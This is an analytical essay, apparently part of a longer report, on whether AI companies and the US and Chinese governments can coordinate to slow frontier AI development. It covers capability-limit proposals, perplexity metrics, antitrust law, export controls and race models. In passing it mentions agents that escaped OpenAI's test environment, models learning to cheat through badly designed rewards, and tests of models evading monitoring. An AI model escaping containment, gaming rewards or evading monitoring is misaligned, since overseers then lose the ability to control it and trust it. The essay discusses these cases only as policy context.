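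The accord mainly gives rival companies a way to talk to each other. The auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, so a competitor learns the results only if the company publishes them. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

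Two proposals in November went further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed certain capability limits until they could monitor their models better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. On the same day Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also tie capability gains to progress in safety. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, compared with 14 days in Anthropic's own trial.

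| Proposal | Who checks | What happens if a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | the company's own staff, auditor and board | no legal penalty |
| OpenAI's common limits | undecided | undecided |
| Amodei's law | public agencies or licensed testers | the government could block training or release |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* makes the criticism that the second row is based on, and adds that OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be. In its essay, OpenAI does identify the problem such a limit should solve. It complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and argues that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

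### Choosing something to measure

Companies can keep to a common limit only if they can tell when one of them has crossed it. Pachocki proposed measuring *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own figures on a logarithmic scale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing math problems. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones.

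A single number is a promising focal point by Schelling's standard, since a model is either past 0.70 or not. But nobody outside OpenAI can check its scores, which come from tests on the company's private code. Laboratories also divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and arguing that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing its score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests of finished models. IT之家's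 *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the results:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

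As a measure, computing power has a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

Kaplan recommends replacing a single number with a combination of tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a waiting period before internal use. This would probably track the danger better, but companies could not follow it tacitly, because someone would have to weigh the results and decide when a company had gone too far. A limit simple enough to work without such a judge may therefore be too crude to be useful.

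The exchange was still a small success for voluntary disclosure. OpenAI revealed information that AI companies normally keep secret, and a competitor did the same less than two weeks later.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, so it could make a joint pause illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight explains that the existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

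Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that allows companies to exchange technical information about cyberattacks. The same reasoning could cover information about a dangerous flaw in a model, but it does not clearly extend to agreements on development speed or release dates. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create an exemption for sharing information about threats. That exemption would also leave open whether companies may agree on development speed.

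This distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement between the companies. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Both can be right, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general rather than an agreement on speed.

Current and former officials mostly doubt that a special exemption is necessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited AI companies to bring specific concerns to the department. But the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

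Even public statements have become legally risky. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever happens to the case, company lawyers now have a reason to discourage statements specific enough to help rivals coordinate, such as those that name a date or a capability level.

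Competition law also prevents companies from binding themselves in the usual way, by contract, because a court will not enforce a contract that violates that law. A company may still decide alone to slow down, or obey a government limit, without an agreement with its rivals.

### The channel that is missing

The companies' main problem is therefore that they have no binding agreement on speed, not that they cannot communicate. They can describe their intentions in public and have met repeatedly in private, although the law makes it risky to discuss pace in detail. They can also partly observe each other, and evaluators and published measurements are making this easier.

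How much this matters depends on which game the companies are playing. If each company would slow down once it saw the others do so, reliable observation might be enough, as it is between the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The statements at Davos and OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards both suggest such a game. But Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies, because a company that planned to keep racing would also want its rivals to believe it was ready to stop. The unilateral delays are better evidence because the companies lost weeks by them, but they don't show that any company would be willing to lose the lead.

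Voluntary restraint is more fragile in a larger group. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its pledges would be enough to endanger the public. If each of the accord's six signatories had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promises, the chance that all six would keep them would be only 53%. At 98% each, it would be 89%. Other developers have promised nothing. If the danger comes from the least careful company, as in Polborn's model, the signatories' restraint could achieve little without a law that covers every developer.

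Amodei's proposed law would provide observation and enforcement, at least for companies under American jurisdiction, but it would still need good tests. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement for risk reports that companies couldn't satisfy on paper while ignoring its purpose.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf objects that the leading company is proposing rules for everyone else just as it prepares to sell shares.

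How the government has consulted the industry gives smaller companies some reason to worry. In August 2026 the White House talked to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia about a framework for reviewing models before release, and had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

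Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. Audits, risk reports and embedded evaluators probably cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so requiring them of everyone would favour incumbents. A capability limit would stop the most advanced company first and let the others catch up. The leader also gives up its lead in the pacing model. But once several companies had reached the limit, they would compete more on price, reputation and existing customers, which could again favour the largest.

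The leaders could sincerely fear the danger and still profit from the rules. A proposal is more credible if it would hurt the company making it. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would hurt a company whose own models speed up its research, but a licensing system with high fixed costs would not.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. That bill would be harder to accuse of protecting incumbents, because the companies closest to superintelligence would lose the most.

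## How far the models fit competition between the United States and China

An American law on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, and no court can enforce a promise between the two governments. But the governments do talk about AI. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold a formal dialogue on the subject.

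### The channels in late 2026

| Date in 2026 | Channel | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September | first AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States | risks and benefits of AI |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | further AI dialogues and a line for reporting AI incidents |
| 2–3 November | military working group in Washington | crisis communication |
| 18–20 November | military working group in Shanghai | unsafe encounters between their forces |
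| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | human involvement in military decisions |
| 27 November (planned) | second AI dialogue | follow-up to the first |
| 14–15 December (planned) | Trump and Xi in Miami | trade, AI regulation and Taiwan |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not clear from public reports whether the second dialogue took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Scientists from both countries have also met unofficially since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

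The United States and China can talk, but none of their announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the race and the military safeguards "two very different" matters and said the United States must stay ahead.

The two governments also describe their agreements in different words. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of the same agreements, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found a larger difference after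 the May summit, when both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Vague terms can keep talks going, but they make a poor focal point because each side can think the other has broken a promise that it never made.

### What a warning can prove

If agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. The incident line could prevent that mistake.

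If an American accident looked like an attack, China would have little reason to believe an explanation afterwards, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. A warning sent before China notices anything is more believable, because it would make a deliberate attack less likely to succeed. Suppose China thinks that 10% of such incidents are deliberate, and that the United States would give an early warning of 80% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower China's estimate of the chance that the incident is deliberate to 0.7%, while the absence of one would raise it to 35%.

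Silence therefore becomes more suspicious once the line exists. This could be dangerous if a company discovers an accident late or hides it, because its government would then have nothing to report. The governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on what to report and how quickly. But in September it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

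The understanding on military AI is even weaker. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limit on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

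If each government wants human control whatever the other does, promising it requires no sacrifice and reveals little about its willingness to slow down. But each has a reason to break the promise if faster decisions win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

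### What winning is worth

After returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins." The winner-take-all models fit if both governments believe this, but one government's belief is enough to start a race.

Suppose in the RAND model the United States values first place at 100 and second place at 20, while China values them at 100 and 80. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first 25% of the time. Any acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 10. The table lists the American payoff first.

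| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 90 | 30, 85 |
| United States accelerates | 70, 75 | 50, 80 |

With these payoffs, the United States accelerates regardless of what China does. China would hold back if the United States did, but it expects the United States to accelerate, so it accelerates too. Both end up worse off than if both had held back. American officials could then take China's acceleration as evidence that China also believes the race has a finish line, even though it does not.

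What each government lets its companies sell or publish may be better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches or budgets. A president who wants support for the industry has reason to exaggerate the prize, and private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI in the United States. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). A government convinced that a small lead would decide everything would hardly let its companies sell a rival so much computing power. China has let DeepSeek and other companies publish the weights of strong models, which anyone can then run and modify.

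Both choices have other possible explanations. American officials may have hoped to keep China dependent on American chips, and a country that is behind loses little by publishing models weaker than its rival's best. Trump has since tightened the chip rules. But in Shenzhen he said he was open to regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". There he treated AI more as a valuable industry than as a contest that someone wins once.

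### Is China running the same race?

Many analysts think that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 sets targets for AI use by people and businesses, including more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the state-run Global Times that he expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time, but thinks China could match or beat the United States in making AI cheap and widely available (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

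One reply is that China may be promoting cheap, practical AI because it is short of chips. A government that wanted to win the race but lacked the chips would do the same while it built up its own chip industry. China's leading laboratories are still developing large models. Moonshot and Zhipu are both working on new flagship models, and Moonshot has relied heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres to train its models.

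China's present behaviour fits both explanations, because the shortage would produce much the same behaviour in either case. A better test will come if Chinese chips improve enough for very large training runs. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether the chips can sustain such runs. The diffusion view will look stronger if the government then directs most of the extra computing power to factories, hospitals and other users, and weaker if it concentrates that power on a national project to train one enormous model.

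Even if the diffusion view is right, it may not reassure the United States. Bessent describes Chinese models as a danger because people use them for cyberattacks, so he may see their spread as a threat in itself.

### Export controls and how each side reads them

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Many Chinese companies responded by renting computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* explains. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, certain overseas data centres now need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

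If Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, originally due in November, may not appear until 2027.

The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Each side describes its own measures as defensive:

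| | Its own measures | The other side's |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI laboratories are "our shield" (Bessent) | Chinese models are "dangerous" (Bessent) |
| China | its laws are "defensive" (commerce ministry) | the new chip rule is meant to suppress China's AI (commerce ministry) |

The Chinese statements date from 1 December, according to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the same day that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

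The competition resembles a security dilemma, but the American position goes beyond fear of being caught unarmed. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent says the best protection is for American laboratories to keep their "substantial lead". Two countries cannot both lead, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a player that insists on being ahead always arms. If Bessent's words reflect American policy, removing China's doubts about American motives would not end the race.

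It is also hard to show that each move provokes the next. The November rule followed a scandal over an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom US media called a suspected Chinese spy, a claim China denies. Officials were also investigating whether the company she led had smuggled chips. The rule was therefore partly a reaction to American politics and suspected evasion of earlier controls, and less clearly to faster Chinese AI development. China threatened countermeasures that week. On 30 November it announced export controls on certain robots, and similar limits on some AI products may follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). But it had not yet resumed its restrictions on rare earths, which would hurt American industry far more and are suspended until 10 January 2027.

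Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, says China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". But a spiral of trade restrictions can slow AI down, because an export control takes computing power away from the rival, while an ordinary arms build-up adds to a country's own weapons.

The chip controls may have the opposite effect in the longer term. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that China's government doesn't want to depend on American chips, because the United States could cut them off at any time, and that the controls only help its push for self-sufficiency. If so, Chinese laboratories would give way to American pressure at first and match it later. The United States would also lose a bargaining tool, since it can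 offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown only while China still wants the chips. MacCarthy's argument is more convincing about China's government than about companies such as Moonshot, which used foreign chips as long as they could get them.

### How well each side can see the gap

Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot", while The Straits Times describes Chinese laboratories as "creeping ever closer" before the latest restrictions. Both can be right, because a country can be years behind in making chips and much closer in the models it trains. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

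Each kind of evidence about the gap has its own blind spot.

American researchers can test a Chinese model with open weights as thoroughly as they like. Chinese researchers cannot examine the unreleased models of American companies in the same way, so they probably know less than the Americans do about the gap between the two countries' models. Researchers cannot tell from published weights how much computing power the developer used or what it is training next.

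Release dates can make a gap look larger than it is. A laboratory's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. If Moonshot moved from the first schedule to the second, it could appear to fall another three months behind even if its research had not slowed.

Copying makes the gap look smaller. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. If distillation matters as much as American companies suggest, China's speed depends partly on America's, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. Most race models leave out this dependence because they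 give each player an independent speed.

Chip counts can be too high or too low. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, so approvals overstate what it received. They also omit smuggled chips and rented computing power. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October although it was on a US blacklist.

The United States may temporarily learn more about Chinese laboratories under the new rule, because data centres that apply for a licence will probably have to describe their Chinese customers. But as those laboratories move to domestic chips, the United States will learn less from its own licences and suppliers. Tighter controls could therefore make a future slowdown harder to verify.

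Chinese discussion of the gap is not fully open either. A post by the Shanghai investor Bob Chen, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared from the internet. Offers to talk can also be misread. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators took American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing. A government that expects this reaction may hesitate to propose a slowdown even if it wants one.

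### Governments are not companies

The models treat each country as one player, but a country's companies often want something different from its government. Early in 2026 the US Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling chips to China. Nvidia passed the conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others, and its top lawyer then presented the Chinese companies' edits to US officials, according to testimony described in Khaleej Times. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and the Chinese companies wanted to buy them, while politicians in Washington and Beijing worried about the consequences.

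The new rule also affects Chinese companies in different ways. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Pressure on China may therefore give some Chinese developers an advantage over others.

Officials within one government also disagree. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although it is formally a Commerce Department rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Disagreements within the US administration have also slowed work on a memorandum to prevent military accidents, which the two countries had agreed to conclude.

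This affects how far governments can rely on each other's promises. Trump could promise Xi that American companies would slow down, but he would need some way to make them do it, such as the law that Amodei proposes. Conversely, American companies might agree to slow down with the government's approval while the government still demanded a lead over China.

### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption in the models | Evidence from the two countries |
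|---|---|
| The rivals cannot talk | false |
| They have no binding agreement on pace | true |
| They learn of each other's progress late | partly true, and probably more so for China |
| Each chooses once | false, since they respond to each other repeatedly |
| Second place is worth almost nothing | American leaders suggest it, but earlier chip sales point the other way |
| Each would slow down if it saw the other do so | untested |

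The repeated version of the RAND model fits better than any game played once, since both governments can retaliate and have sometimes held back. Whether it predicts restraint depends on how long a secret acceleration would stay hidden and how likely one side would be to win in that time. Nobody outside the two governments can estimate either with much confidence.

In the models where states pause out of fear, the outcome depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. The frontrunner in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* pauses alone only if it fears catastrophe enough. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", so his fear is probably well below that level. Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control, but so far neither leader has slowed AI development for that purpose.

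There is even less evidence for deterrence by sabotage. Neither government has publicly said that it would attack a rival's project to prevent a particular level of AI progress. A government could use the incident line to explain an accident, but a rival planning sabotage would have no reason to use it.
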